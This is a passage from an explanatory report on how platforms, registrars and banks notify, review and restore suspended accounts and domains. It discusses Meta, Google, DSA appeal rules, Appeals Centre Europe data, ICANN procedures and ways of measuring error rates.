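Google accused Dunnagan of bot creation, but its later public explanation pointed to hijacking. Unlike a bot operator, the holder of a hijacked account is a victim and should be asked to prove who they are. If Google had asked Dunnagan to confirm that he had just started a trial, he could have answered in a minute. Google has since promised to let many more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message, though this will not work in every case.

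That weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that a payment for fried chicken at a convenience store had frozen his Google Payments account. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and then suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Nobody has confirmed this sequence, but if one restriction can trigger others, the notice for the first should list every service that will stop.

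Notices should be just as clear about deletion. Google said that it had suspended Dunnagan's account only temporarily and was not deleting any data. Other users replied that their files and e-mails were gone by the time they regained access, though these reports are also unconfirmed. If a notice gave a date before which the company would delete nothing, customers would know how long they had to act and could hold the company to that date.

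### The Oversight Board's first account case

Until 2026, Meta's Oversight Board could review single posts but not closed accounts. That changed with the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a pilot decision of 4 June about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta itself referred the case. The five posts date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

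Two of the posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third directed a sexual insult at her, and the other two attacked politicians and a couple whom the account holder accused of belonging to a religious minority. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. After a first internal review, Meta removed only the insult. When she complained again, Meta found the threats and permanently disabled the account and others linked to the same man.

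The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It judged the threats against the journalist credible and saw permanent closure as the least intrusive measure that would protect her. It criticized only how Meta handles accounts in general.

Meta closes accounts either for one "egregious" violation or after enough strikes, which are recorded violations that expire after a year. Users have to piece the system together from several pages that contradict each other. On one page, a 30-day restriction on creating content follows five strikes, and on another it follows ten. Even a notice that cited one of these rules correctly would leave the account holder unsure how close the account was to closure.

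Instagram also had no step between a ban on livestreaming and permanent loss of the account. Meta had restricted this account ten times, seven times for 30 days, and each time the man lost only the ability to broadcast live. The threats were ordinary posts, so he could keep publishing them. Accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't broadcast live, so the penalty has no effect on them. The Board suggested a read-only period, or a long suspension with an end date where there are mitigating circumstances.

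Meta also failed the journalist by not reviewing either threat quickly, which the Board said exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". A target without contacts inside the company would have had no recourse. The Board added that the delay was unfair to the account holder, who might have corrected his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. That argument is weak for a man who carried on after ten restrictions and probably knew without a notice that a bullseye was a threat. It is much stronger for an ordinary user, who can't learn from a warning that arrives months after the post.

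The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some had lost accounts after strangers took them over. One comment, *How best to ensure due process and fairness* (2026), came from someone who had hired a lawyer to send Meta a formal demand letter and was still waiting for an answer.

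Nobody checked the commenters' stories, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments can't show how often Meta is wrong. They do show that users worry about a different kind of case from the one Meta referred to the Board, which involved documented violations and an obvious danger. The Board never heard from the account holder in that case. Few of the commenters would object to that ban, and they can't learn from the ruling whether their own bans were justified.

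Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and no formal recommendations. On notices, the principles ask companies to:

- tell users of each warning or penalty when they impose it, in a language the user understands, with the rule, the sanction and the ways to appeal;
- disclose what part automation played, and whether a government asked for the review or the ban;
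- keep a downloadable record of past violations, penalties and pending appeals;
- give people who have lost an account continued access to the reasons.

Other principles cover published thresholds for each penalty, fairer appeals, statistics on closed accounts, and a programme for platforms to warn each other about people who credibly threaten violence. The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the decision, which adopted many of its proposals.

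When the Board took the case in January, Meta promised to implement the decision. Because the Board then upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations, the promise did not oblige Meta to change anything. McConnell, a Board member, credits Meta for an AI support assistant, launched earlier in 2026, that helps users see why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. On 2 December the Board announced another case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases.

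### Reasons for saying less

Companies often defend vague notices by arguing that detailed ones would teach offenders to evade detection, which is true of some information. If Google told bot operators that it flags accounts that start a free trial after long inactivity, they would keep their accounts active. But a phisher already knows what is on the phishing page and learns from the outage that somebody found it. A notice can therefore describe the abusive item in full and leave out the signals, weights and cut-offs the software used to detect it.

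When describing the item is not enough, the invented registrar can estimate whether to disclose a signal too. Suppose disclosure gets an innocent small site restored in 4 hours instead of 24. At $100 an hour, that saves $2,000, the same amount that promptly suspending one phishing site saves. Among 100 flags on the newest names, about five are wrong, so disclosure saves $10,000, but it costs more than it saves if it helps more than five of the other 95 escape. Among 100 flags on older names, about 91 are wrong, so disclosure would be worthwhile even if all nine real offenders escaped. But criminals can use what they learn from older names to avoid detection on new ones, so the registrar should disclose only signals that are hard to avoid.

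When an operator has to keep a signal secret, it can ask for proof that an honest customer can easily give, such as an invoice or a code sent to their phone. This replaces part of the explanation, but it only works for questions of identity. A customer accused of posting illegal images still needs to know which images.

People who report accounts may also need protection. Article 17 requires a host to name the reporter only where strictly necessary. A journalist who reports a threat should stay anonymous, and the threat is enough evidence for the notice. A shop accused of copying a product has a better claim to know who complained, because its defence may be a licence from that company.

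The law bars banks from making some disclosures. A bank that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious-activity report, a confidential report to the authorities. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has done so. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation.

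Neither law requires complete silence. The American rules keep the report secret, but they let a bank disclose the underlying facts and documents as long as the customer does not learn that the bank reported the transaction. A bank can tell the customer how much it is holding, which payments will continue, which documents it wants, when it will next write and how to complain. It can also offer money for rent and food where the law allows.

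If a bank explains every ordinary hold and writes "we cannot discuss this" only after filing a report of suspicious activity, criminals will soon learn that the phrase means they have been reported. The bank should send the same neutral notice for every hold under review, whether or not it has filed a report, and give the reasons once it is free to do so. Some customers with a harmless mismatch in their paperwork will then wait longer for an explanation. The bank must not invent a reason, such as a technical fault, because an innocent customer would then wait for a repair instead of sending documents.

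### Two notices for one suspension

Suppose a hacker puts a phishing page on the three-week-old website of a bakery, and the invented registrar's software puts the domain on hold. A poor notice might read:

> Dear customer,
>
> We have suspended one or more of your services because of a violation of our Terms of Service. Our systems detected abusive activity. For security reasons we cannot share further details. Please do not reply to this message.
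>
> Reference: 7741903

The bakery's owner can't tell from this which service has stopped, what to delete or whether to suspect a hacker. A better notice for the same hold might read:

> At 10:10 UTC on 14 October we put lindenbakery.example on hold, so your website and email at that name have stopped working. Your other domain names still work. At 10:02 we found a page at lindenbakery.example/img/secure/login.html that copies a bank's login page and sends passwords to another server. Section 8.2 of our terms forbids phishing. We attach a screenshot because you may not be able to see the page, as such pages are often shown only to some visitors. Software found the page and placed the hold, and no employee has checked it yet. If nobody confirms the hold by 14:10 UTC today, it will end automatically. If it is confirmed, it will end at 10:10 UTC on 21 October unless new evidence shows that the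 name is still dangerous. We will not delete your domain during the hold, and you can still renew it. If you did not create this page, someone may have broken into your site. Ask your web host to delete the page and fix the security hole, and change your passwords. Then reply to this message or call the number on our website at any hour. You do not need to log in. If you think we are wrong, you can appeal free of charge in the same way, and you can also go to court.

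The registrar sends this notice to the owner's private e-mail address and a shorter version to the owner's phone. It leaves out the model's score, the threshold and the location from which the software opened the page. The hacker may read it too, but would learn little except that the registrar had found the page. Software can fill in everything from the case file except the advice about a break-in. The registrar should write that advice once for each kind of abuse and have someone outside the abuse desk check that it is clear.

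## Running an appeal that restores service in time

The notice told the bakery's owner to reply to the message or call a number. This helps only if a person who can lift the hold answers while the bakery still has customers. The registrar has to decide in advance who receives the reply, how long they have, what they review and what happens to the website in the meantime.

### A channel that works from outside the account

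A suspension often blocks the channel that the customer would use to complain about it. Email to addresses at a suspended domain fails, and a customer who can't log in can't reach a help form behind a login page.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. She could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which did not resolve the matter, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after* (2026). Within minutes of pressing "appeal", she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again, according to a CBC News report cited in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* attributes the closure to Meta's AI. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so outsiders cannot tell whether she broke a rule.

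Software can help at this stage by answering at any hour, giving the appeal a number, and adding the facts a reviewer will need to the case file. But Ault said the chatbots could neither reopen her case nor pass it to somebody who could. The New York Times had described American users in the same position in July, and Meta restored some of their accounts only after the newspaper pointed them out. The newspaper chose those cases, so they don't show how often Meta is wrong.

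Canada has no equivalent of the DSA, so its privacy regulator used data protection law. That law lets people see the information a company holds about them, including the information behind a suspension, and challenge its accuracy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) had been raising such complaints with Meta since February 2025. Meta replied that most affected users could find the appeal process, that it wrongly disabled few accounts, and that every Canadian user learned which rule they had broken. Complaints kept rising, and the commissioner opened an investigation on 28 April 2026. Five months later, according to SmarterArticles, Ault was told that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Hers is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that every Canadian user learned the specific rule.

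On 3 December the commissioner published a letter in which Meta agreed to use reasonable efforts to fix the problem within six months. The company is to make the option to request a review more prominent and to ask appellants only for the information and steps the process needs. The letter contains no finding or admission of wrongdoing, and the commissioner can resume the investigation if Meta has not corrected a failure within 30 days of written notice. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports 60 complaints from locked-out people, which excludes anyone who did not think to write to a privacy regulator. A more prominent review option would not have helped Ault, who found the existing one and received an answer within minutes.

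The hypothetical registrar can accept appeals by reply to the notice, by telephone and through a web form that needs no login. It identifies the customer by the case number and contact details on file before any suspected takeover, because a hacker may also appeal. Every appeal gets an automatic acknowledgement that states when a person will answer by.

### What Article 20 requires

The main legal model for an internal appeal is Article 20 of the DSA, which binds platforms above the small-business threshold. Users can complain electronically and free of charge about removed or hidden posts, closed accounts and withheld earnings, and people who reported something can complain if the platform left it up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way. If a complaint gives the platform enough reason to think its decision was wrong, it must reverse the decision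 without undue delay. It must explain the outcome to the person who complained and mention the outside dispute bodies. Qualified staff must supervise the process.

Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. The qualified member of staff may be the person who approved the suspension, and the platform need not restore service while it decides. An appeal process copied from the article would be lawful but might still restore service too late to help the business.

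### Putting hours on the clock

The break-even formula can supply the missing number, because it gives the longest outage that the evidence justifies. For a flag that is right 49% of the time, that limit was 19 hours for the small site and 23 minutes for the shop, so a single deadline will be too slow for some customers. An operator that can't answer every appeal at once should at least start with the appeals where waiting costs most. The expected cost of an hour's wait is the chance that the customer is innocent multiplied by what the customer loses in an hour. For a shop that loses $5,000 an hour and has a 20% chance of being innocent, that is $1,000. For a small site that loses $100 an hour and has a 90% chance, it is $90, so the shop goes first even though it is probably guilty.

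This ordering would always put a personal site that earns nothing last, so every appeal also needs a maximum wait, such as 24 hours. The limit will have little effect unless the operator faces a consequence for missing it, and the obvious one is that the hold ends.

Registrars have resisted fixed deadlines in a related setting. In May 2026, members of ICANN's working group on associated domain checks discussed whether to set a time limit for the checks or keep the contract's word "promptly". ICANN's *2026-05-11 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026) records that many feared rigid deadlines would lead to rushed investigations and more false positives, while others wanted deadlines for accountability and consistency. That fear is reasonable when an investigation can end in a suspension, but it matters less in an appeal, because an operator that runs out of time can restore the service and keep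 investigating.

Criminals will appeal too, hoping that the registrar misses its deadline. The registrar can limit this by starting the clock only when an appeal addresses the allegation, so "I did nothing wrong, restore my domain" would not start it. If the alleged phishing page still has its password form, a reviewer can reject the appeal in a minute or two. Phishers who hold hundreds of domains will tend to send hundreds of similar appeals, which one person can judge together.

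### Someone new, with the whole file

The person who decides the appeal should not be the person who approved the suspension. People defend their own decisions, and on a small team they also defend their colleagues'. If two reviewers always hear appeals against each other, each has a reason to uphold the other's decisions. To avoid this, two small registrars could exchange a few appeals a week, with suitable privacy terms, or a registrar could send a random sample of its rejected appeals to an outside lawyer. The new reviewer should assess the page and the customer's reply before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, for the same reason that first reviewers should not see the model's score too early.

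When software alone has placed a hold, the first employee to review it is not hearing an appeal. The bakery's hold needed confirmation within four hours. If the owner replies within that time, the reply should go to whoever makes that check, and the owner should still be able to appeal to a different person afterwards. Otherwise customers use up their only appeal to get a human decision the registrar already owed them.

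The customer also needs the evidence. The registrar can send the relevant parts of the case file (the screenshot, the saved page, the times and the reasons) without waiting for a request. It may withhold anything the notice was allowed to omit, but the appeal reviewer must see the withheld material. The registrar should not win on evidence that only the first reviewer has seen.

### Who has to prove what

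After the Thai freezes, a police commander said that innocent account holders had to come forward and prove their innocence. An honest customer often can't do this. The bakery's owner, for example, can't show that she did not upload a page the registrar claims to have found.

The registrar should have to meet the same burden on appeal as at the start, showing that the abuse more likely than not existed and, by clear and convincing evidence, that the customer is responsible. The customer should supply only what the customer alone can have, such as an invoice or a message from the host confirming a repair. If the registrar has lost its screenshot and the page is gone, the customer should win the appeal and get the service back.

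A host's confirmation that it removed a phishing page and closed the security hole can greatly reduce the probability that the domain holder is responsible. Suppose the registrar is 80% sure that the holder put up the page, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that 60% of hacked customers can produce such a confirmation but only 5% of criminals can. A hacked customer is then 12 times as likely as a criminal to produce it, so the odds fall to 4 to 12, or a 25% probability that the holder is responsible. The registrar needs to estimate these figures from its own closed cases and revise them once criminals learn to forge the confirmation. It can easily check for forgery by calling the host's published number.

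A party's failure to respond proves little, so a reviewer should still decide the case on the evidence in the file, as a conscientious court does when a defendant fails to appear.

### Restoring service while the appeal is open

An operator can remove much of the harm of a slow appeal by restoring the service before deciding the appeal, though the holder may be a criminal who puts the page back. The break-even thresholds for the original suspension apply here too, so the registrar should keep a small site offline through a 24-hour wait only if it is more than 55% sure, and through a 72-hour wait only if it is more than 78% sure. If reviewers are 60% sure, the registrar may keep the site offline while the appeals desk answers within a day, but should restore it when the desk falls three days behind.

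Software can repeat this comparison every hour using the actual length of the queue. Understaffing then harms the operator's enforcement as well as its customers. Criminals could exploit this by flooding the desk with appeals, so the software should never release a name while it can still detect the abusive page there.

Providers can restore service in part. A registrar can restore a domain name but keep a transfer lock and a block on new purchases. A platform can let a seller fulfil existing orders, and a bank can release wages while it holds the disputed sum.

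The bakery's appeal might run as follows. The owner replies at 10:40 that the page is not hers and that her host has just deleted it. The software acknowledges the message, opens the address from three countries and finds nothing. A reviewer phones the host, lifts the hold at 11:20 and schedules hourly checks of the address for the next week. The website has been offline for 70 minutes, or longer for some visitors.

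### Outside review under Article 21

If the internal appeal fails, Article 21 of the DSA lets a platform's user take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee and can still go to court. The body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex disputes. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

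Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and complete enough to process. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed material within 30 days of a request, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It issued over 10,200 decisions, after 65 days on average, and 7,378 of them were default decisions. In the other 2,907, it saw the material and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

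| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left material up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The platform removed material | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The 59% mostly reflects people who wanted something taken down, such as hate speech that a platform had refused to remove. The relevant figure for someone who has lost an account is 35%, but it is weak evidence about suspensions in general, because it comes from the few cases in which the platform supplied the material, and people who appeal are not a random sample of those who were suspended.

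Account suspensions became the centre's biggest category as soon as it began accepting them in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received over 14,000 requests from individual users, more than 5,000 of them in scope. It could review fewer than 150 of those, or under 3%. Meta supplied material in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so many of the people who wrote to Meta's Oversight Board about stolen accounts and false accusations would have to find another body.

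Some platforms said they could not find the material, although the user had sent the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed were enough. Others sent only the short description from the user's profile. In some cases, platforms argued that a suspension for repeatedly sharing possibly violating material falls outside Article 21, which the centre rejects. The centre's request may be part of the problem. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but most eligible suspensions were for breaches of account policies, and an account closed because it looked fake may have no offending post. The platform could still send the file that led to the decision, which is what a reviewer needs.

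### Why a default win may restore nothing

A user who wins by default usually cannot enforce the decision, because the centre can only recommend that the platform restore the account. Since nobody outside the platform has seen the evidence, the decision contains no finding that the user kept the rules, and the platform has no new reason to change its mind. A platform that ignored the request for the file can leave the suspension in place by ignoring the decision too. By then the user has waited at least a month and often two. A business losing $100 an hour would lose $156,000 in 65 days.

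Platforms are more likely to carry out decisions made after a real review, though they don't always do so. TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user suspended for hate speech over a post that broke no rule. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the complaint. But the centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups about material that had stayed online, and it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It still lacks consistent information on what happens after its decisions, including defaults.

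Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are working on recommended practices, but an operator can solve the problem for its own customers sooner by promising in its terms to carry out the outside decision within a day and to concede the appeal if it fails to send the file. Customers could then enforce these promises as a contract. Operators will worry that they would have to restore service to criminals whenever a file goes missing. They can prevent this by storing the file when they suspend, and they can open a new case if fresh evidence appears.

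### Outside panels for domain names

Registrars and registries have no duty under Article 21, but the .org registry lets holders of names it has suspended for abuse appeal to an outside panel. The panel reviews only the registry's own suspensions, so a .org customer whose registrar suspended the name depends on whatever the registrar offers. The website is already offline when the appeal begins.

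Uniform Rapid Suspension, ICANN's fast procedure for clear trademark cases, lets the holder respond before the name is suspended. The registry must lock the name within 24 hours of receiving notice of the complaint, which prevents its transfer but leaves the website running. The holder then has 14 days to respond. The examiner aims to decide within three business days and, barring extraordinary circumstances, must do so within five days of the response. If the examiner suspends the name, the holder can appeal within 14 days, but the name stays suspended during the appeal.

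The procedure also handles missing answers more carefully than Article 21 has in practice. If the holder does not answer, an examiner still reviews the complaint and decides on the evidence, and the holder has six months after the notice of default to ask for a fresh review.

A registrar should not copy the order of events, because a phishing page can't stay online for 14 days while a case is pending, but it can copy the short deadline for the decision. If an examiner can weigh a trademark claim in three business days, a reviewer can probably check a page and a host's message in one. If the abusive page is already gone, the registrar can lock the domain without placing it on hold.

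### The appeal that ICANN has postponed

The working group on associated domain checks could have proposed such an appeal for every name under a generic top-level domain, but it decided that this was outside its remit because, in its view, the checks only find related names and any suspension that follows falls under the existing contract. According to the ICANN notes of its May call, members wanted an appeal mechanism added to a list of topics for the GNSO Council to consider later. They also accepted that the group should discuss whether remedies existed if the checks themselves harmed legitimate customers.

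Nobody at a meeting in Seville on 10 June 2026 opposed the idea of an appeal. Dennis Tan of Verisign, speaking for the registries, supported a separate policy process on what registrants can do when action against abuse goes wrong. He said the registrars supported it too, and proposed starting the groundwork before the formal launch, according to ICANN's transcript, *Joint Session* (2026). Michaela Nakayama Shapiro of ARTICLE 19, representing the non-commercial users, said they were "very keen". She had argued in CircleID's *Looking Ahead* for a policy process devoted to standard dispute and recourse mechanisms.

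The agreement has produced little text. An early draft of the checks proposal had a seventh recommendation listing ideas for future work. By June the group had dropped it, and each constituency was to send a letter through its representatives on the GNSO Council. The non-commercial users wanted their letter to ask for reports on what registrars did after a check, including when they did nothing.

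There is a sound argument for the order ICANN has chosen. A narrow process finishes sooner, and every month without the checks leaves criminals with domain names that registrars could have found. The drawback is that registrars will have to look for more names to suspend before customers get a right to contest the result. Shapiro expected the work on remedies to come only after other processes in the queue. The checks process began in March 2026, and under its June plan the final report was due in June 2027, 15 months after the start. A remedies process that started then and took as long would end in September 2028, and any vote by the Council or the board would come later. The checks group has since published its draft six months ahead of plan, so the actual date could be earlier.

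If ICANN writes an appeal rule, the policy itself would have to include a maximum wait, a different decision-maker and a duty to restore service. Owen Smigelski, who chairs the registrars' group and worked in ICANN's compliance department for seven years, warned in Seville that anything outside the policy, such as an advisory, does not bind a registrar. Tan pointed out that even a policy recommendation need not pass word for word into the final policy.

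A registrar can add an appeal process to its own terms this month. Nothing in the Seville transcript is a reason to wait, and the costs are mostly wages.

### When thousands appeal at once

Two reviewers who each spend 6.5 hours a day on cases, at 20 minutes a case, clear 39 appeals a day. An appeal takes longer than a first check, which takes six minutes, because the reviewer has to read the reply, look at the page again and write an answer. For the hypothetical registrar, 39 a day would be enough in ordinary weeks.

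Suppose a faulty rule then suspends 5,000 innocent names. Because the names are new, the looser volume cap allows the suspensions, and an employee who sees a misleading sample approves the whole batch. If half of the owners appeal, the 2,500 appeals will take 64 days to review. If 20 ordinary appeals also arrive each day, reviewers can clear only 19 a day from the backlog, which then takes 132 days. Clearing the 2,500 in one day would need about 130 reviewers, more than any registrar of this size could find or train overnight.

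If every hold expires after seven days, the desk will have decided 273 of the appeals by then, and the remaining sites will come back online when their holds expire. Each small site will still have lost up to $16,800, and all 5,000 together up to about $84 million. If holds have no expiry date, the last person in the queue waits more than two months, and the 2,500 owners who did not appeal stay offline until someone happens to review their cases. Thailand had the same problem in September 2025, when banks froze accounts far faster than officials reviewed them.

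When a faulty rule suspends the domain names of 5,000 owners, the registrar should reverse every suspension the rule caused, without waiting for appeals. All the owners would make the same argument, that the rule is wrong, and the registrar needs to hear it only once. The case file records which model version and rule led to each hold, so software can list the affected names in seconds.

To notice a faulty rule, the registrar should first count appeals separately for each rule and raise an alarm when one rule suddenly draws many more than usual. It should then stop new suspensions under that rule, and the reviewers should put the queue aside to check 20 random cases. They should draw these from all of the rule's suspensions, because innocent owners may be more likely to appeal. At 20 minutes each, this takes two people three hours and 20 minutes. If 18 of the 20 names are innocent, the share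 of innocent names among all the rule's suspensions is very probably above two-thirds, and the registrar can lift every hold that rests on that rule alone.

The release will also restore some real phishing names. If the rule caught 500 of them, keeping all the names on hold for another day to sort them would cost the innocent sites $12 million, while releasing the phishing names would do at most $1 million of harm, at $2,000 each. The registrar can reduce that harm by keeping the hold on any name for which it has separate evidence, such as its own screenshot of a password form, and suspending the others again one by one as evidence appears. If it finishes the release within four hours of the first suspensions, the innocent sites lose $2 million instead of $84 million, so the bulk-restore tool deserves the same testing as the suspension tool.

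The registrar should also undo the rule's other effects. It should tell owners who never appealed that their website is back and that the mistake was the registrar's. It should close the open appeals as won, delete the suspensions from customers' records so that they do not count against them later, and send corrections to any list or partner to which it reported the names. Otherwise, a blocklist that copied the error could keep the bakery's e-mail out of its customers' inboxes long after its website has returned.

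## Measuring how often the system is wrong

To find out how often it is wrong, an operator has to check cases that nobody has contested. A sudden jump in appeals can expose a faulty rule, but in an ordinary week a registrar learns little about its mistakes from appeals, because some innocent customers never appeal and some phishers always do.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The hypothetical registrar suspends about 500 names a day, and 20 of these suspensions (4%) are wrong. Half of the 20 wronged holders appeal, as do 24 (5%) of the other 480, since an appeal takes a phisher almost no effort. If the appeals desk decides every case correctly, it reverses 10 of 34 decisions, an overturn rate of 29%. Treating that as the share of all suspensions that are wrong would overstate the problem sevenfold.

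The registrar could also understate the error rate by dividing the 10 reversals by all 500 suspensions. That gives an "accuracy" of 98%, but it counts the suspensions of the ten wronged holders who stayed silent as correct. All the figures in this table come from the same day.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| Overturn rate | 10 of 34 appeals | 29% |
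| Share of suspensions that the desk reversed | 10 of 500 | 2% |
| Share of innocent names that the registrar suspended | 20 of 1,998,000 | 0.001% |

A customer who has just lost a domain, or a court judging the registrar's procedure, needs the 4%. The overturn rate differs from it because wronged holders are more likely to appeal. Let e be the share of suspensions that are wrong, a the share of wronged holders who appeal, and b the share of the others who appeal. Then

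overturn rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

The odds of a reversal on appeal are the odds of an error multiplied by a/b. Here the odds of an error are 20 to 480 and a/b is 10, because wronged holders are ten times as likely to appeal, so the odds of a reversal are 200 to 480, or 10 to 24. Nobody can calculate the error rate from the overturn rate without knowing a/b, and registrars with very different error rates can publish nearly the same overturn rate.

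| Wrong suspensions out of 500 | Wronged holders who appeal | Other holders who appeal | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 20 (4%) | 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 150 (30%) | 10% | 10% | 30% |

An operator can also improve its figures by making appeals harder, and managers whose bonuses depend on those figures have a reason to do so. If a confusing form deters all but two of the 20 wronged holders from appealing, the registrar's overturn rate falls from 29% to 8% and its "accuracy" rises from 98% to 99.6%, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

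### The Commission's 30%

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the act began to apply, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. This is good evidence that the right to appeal matters, because platforms would probably have left most of those decisions in place if nobody had complained.

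The figure does not show that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that eight large social networks sent 630 million statements of reasons to the Commission's public database in the second half of 2025 alone. If the other half-years were similar, the reversals would equal about 2% of all decisions. This estimate is rough because the reversals also cover platforms outside those eight. Including those platforms' decisions would lower the share, but the error rate would be higher if it included mistakes that nobody appealed.

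A platform that reverses a decision isn't always admitting an error, either. It may restore a listing because the seller corrected it, or restore a post because a review would cost more than the post is worth. The 30% figure also covers both hidden comments and closed business accounts, and decisions by both software and staff. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so in most cases the company that judged whether a decision was wrong had also written the rule.

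Outside dispute bodies see an even more selective group of cases. They overturned 52% of the cases they closed in that half-year, but these came from about 1,800 disputes. Appeals Centre Europe still rarely receives the material it needs to judge an account suspension. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as "the sole public metric of accuracy", according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

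### Auditing suspensions at random

The most direct way to measure the error rate is to judge a random sample of suspensions again. If auditors find 16 errors among 400 suspensions, the estimate is 4%, and the true share is probably between about 2% and 6%. Narrowing that range to between 3% and 5% would take 1,600 cases. If the invented registrar audits 400 suspensions a month, one reviewer would have to check about 13 a day, which takes less than four and a half hours at 20 minutes each.

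The auditors must not know what the first reviewer or the model decided. An auditor who receives only suspended domain names knows the decision in every case. To hide it, the registrar can mix in an equal number of names that its software examined and left alone, and give the auditors saved copies of the pages, since a blank page would reveal the suspension. This doubles the work, but the additional cases also help to measure missed abuse.

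Auditors also make mistakes, which badly distort a low error rate. Suppose 16 of 400 suspensions are wrong, and auditors catch all 16 but also wrongly fault 2% of the 384 correct ones. They would report about 24 errors, or 6% instead of 4%. A second auditor should therefore judge every case in which the first disagreed with the original decision. They should also recheck some cases in which the first agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can lower the error count but not raise it.

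A single overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 25 of the 500 daily suspensions concern sites in languages that were scarce in the model's training data, and 23% of those are wrong, against 3% of the rest. The overall rate is still 4%. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 sites from the smaller group, and five errors among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. The registrar should sample more cases from that group, for example 200 from it and 300 from the rest, and then weight the results by each group's share of all suspensions. If it pooled the 500 sampled cases without weighting, it would report an error rate of 11%, because the smaller group would be overrepresented.

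Operators often don't know a customer's language or background, and they should not collect sensitive data to find out. They can find most of the large differences in error rates between groups of customers using what they already have on file, such as the language of the page, the billing country, the age of the domain name and the size of the customer.

### Releasing a few flagged cases on purpose

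An audit works when the case file contains evidence a reviewer can assess. It works poorly for suspensions that rest on a prediction, such as a blocked card payment or a hold on a domain name that has never had a website, because the suspension prevents the event that would have shown whether the prediction was right. If the operator then retrains its model on its own decisions, it treats every blocked case as fraud and trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

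A firm can measure how often its system is wrong by letting a small random share of flagged cases through and seeing what happens. Suppose that each month a bank's system flags 10,000 payments of less than $50 to be blocked. The bank approves 200 of them at random and waits 90 days. If customers dispute 60 and never question the other 140, about 70% of the system's blocks on these small payments are stopping genuine purchases, with a likely range of 64% to 76%. Refunds cost the bank at most $3,000, and no customer loses money as long as the bank refunds disputed payments without argument.

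The software has to choose which cases to release, because employees would tend to release the ones that look harmless. The operator also has to limit the experiment to cases in which a wrong release would do little damage. A registrar should never release a domain name with a live password form to improve its statistics, because that would expose strangers to harm without their consent. The registrar can release some flagged names that have no page yet and check them every hour.

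Results for domain names are less certain than results for payments. Criminals leave some names idle for months, so a name that stays quiet for 90 days is not necessarily harmless. The registrar would overstate its errors if it counted every quiet name as a mistaken suspension, and it should keep checking those names after it publishes the first estimate.

### Looking for abuse that nobody flagged

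An operator can eliminate wrongful suspensions by suspending nobody, so it must also measure how much abuse it misses. The hypothetical registrar's software misses 100 of the 2,000 abusive names. Only about one in 20,000 of the nearly two million unflagged names is abusive, so a random sample of 400 of them would have a 2% chance of including at least one.

The registrar can focus its audit where missed abuse is more likely. Suppose half of the missed names are among the 2,000 unflagged names with the highest scores. Auditing 400 of those would find about ten, enough for a rough estimate. The registrar also needs a smaller sample of the low-scoring names, because an old model may not recognize a new kind of fraud. Outside reports reveal misses too. If someone reports a phishing page on a name that the software had cleared, that counts as a miss even if the registrar later suspends the name.

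Most companies probably don't search this thoroughly, so a published catch rate usually means the share of known violations that the software found. It leaves out violations that neither the software nor anyone else noticed.

### What platforms mean by "accurate"

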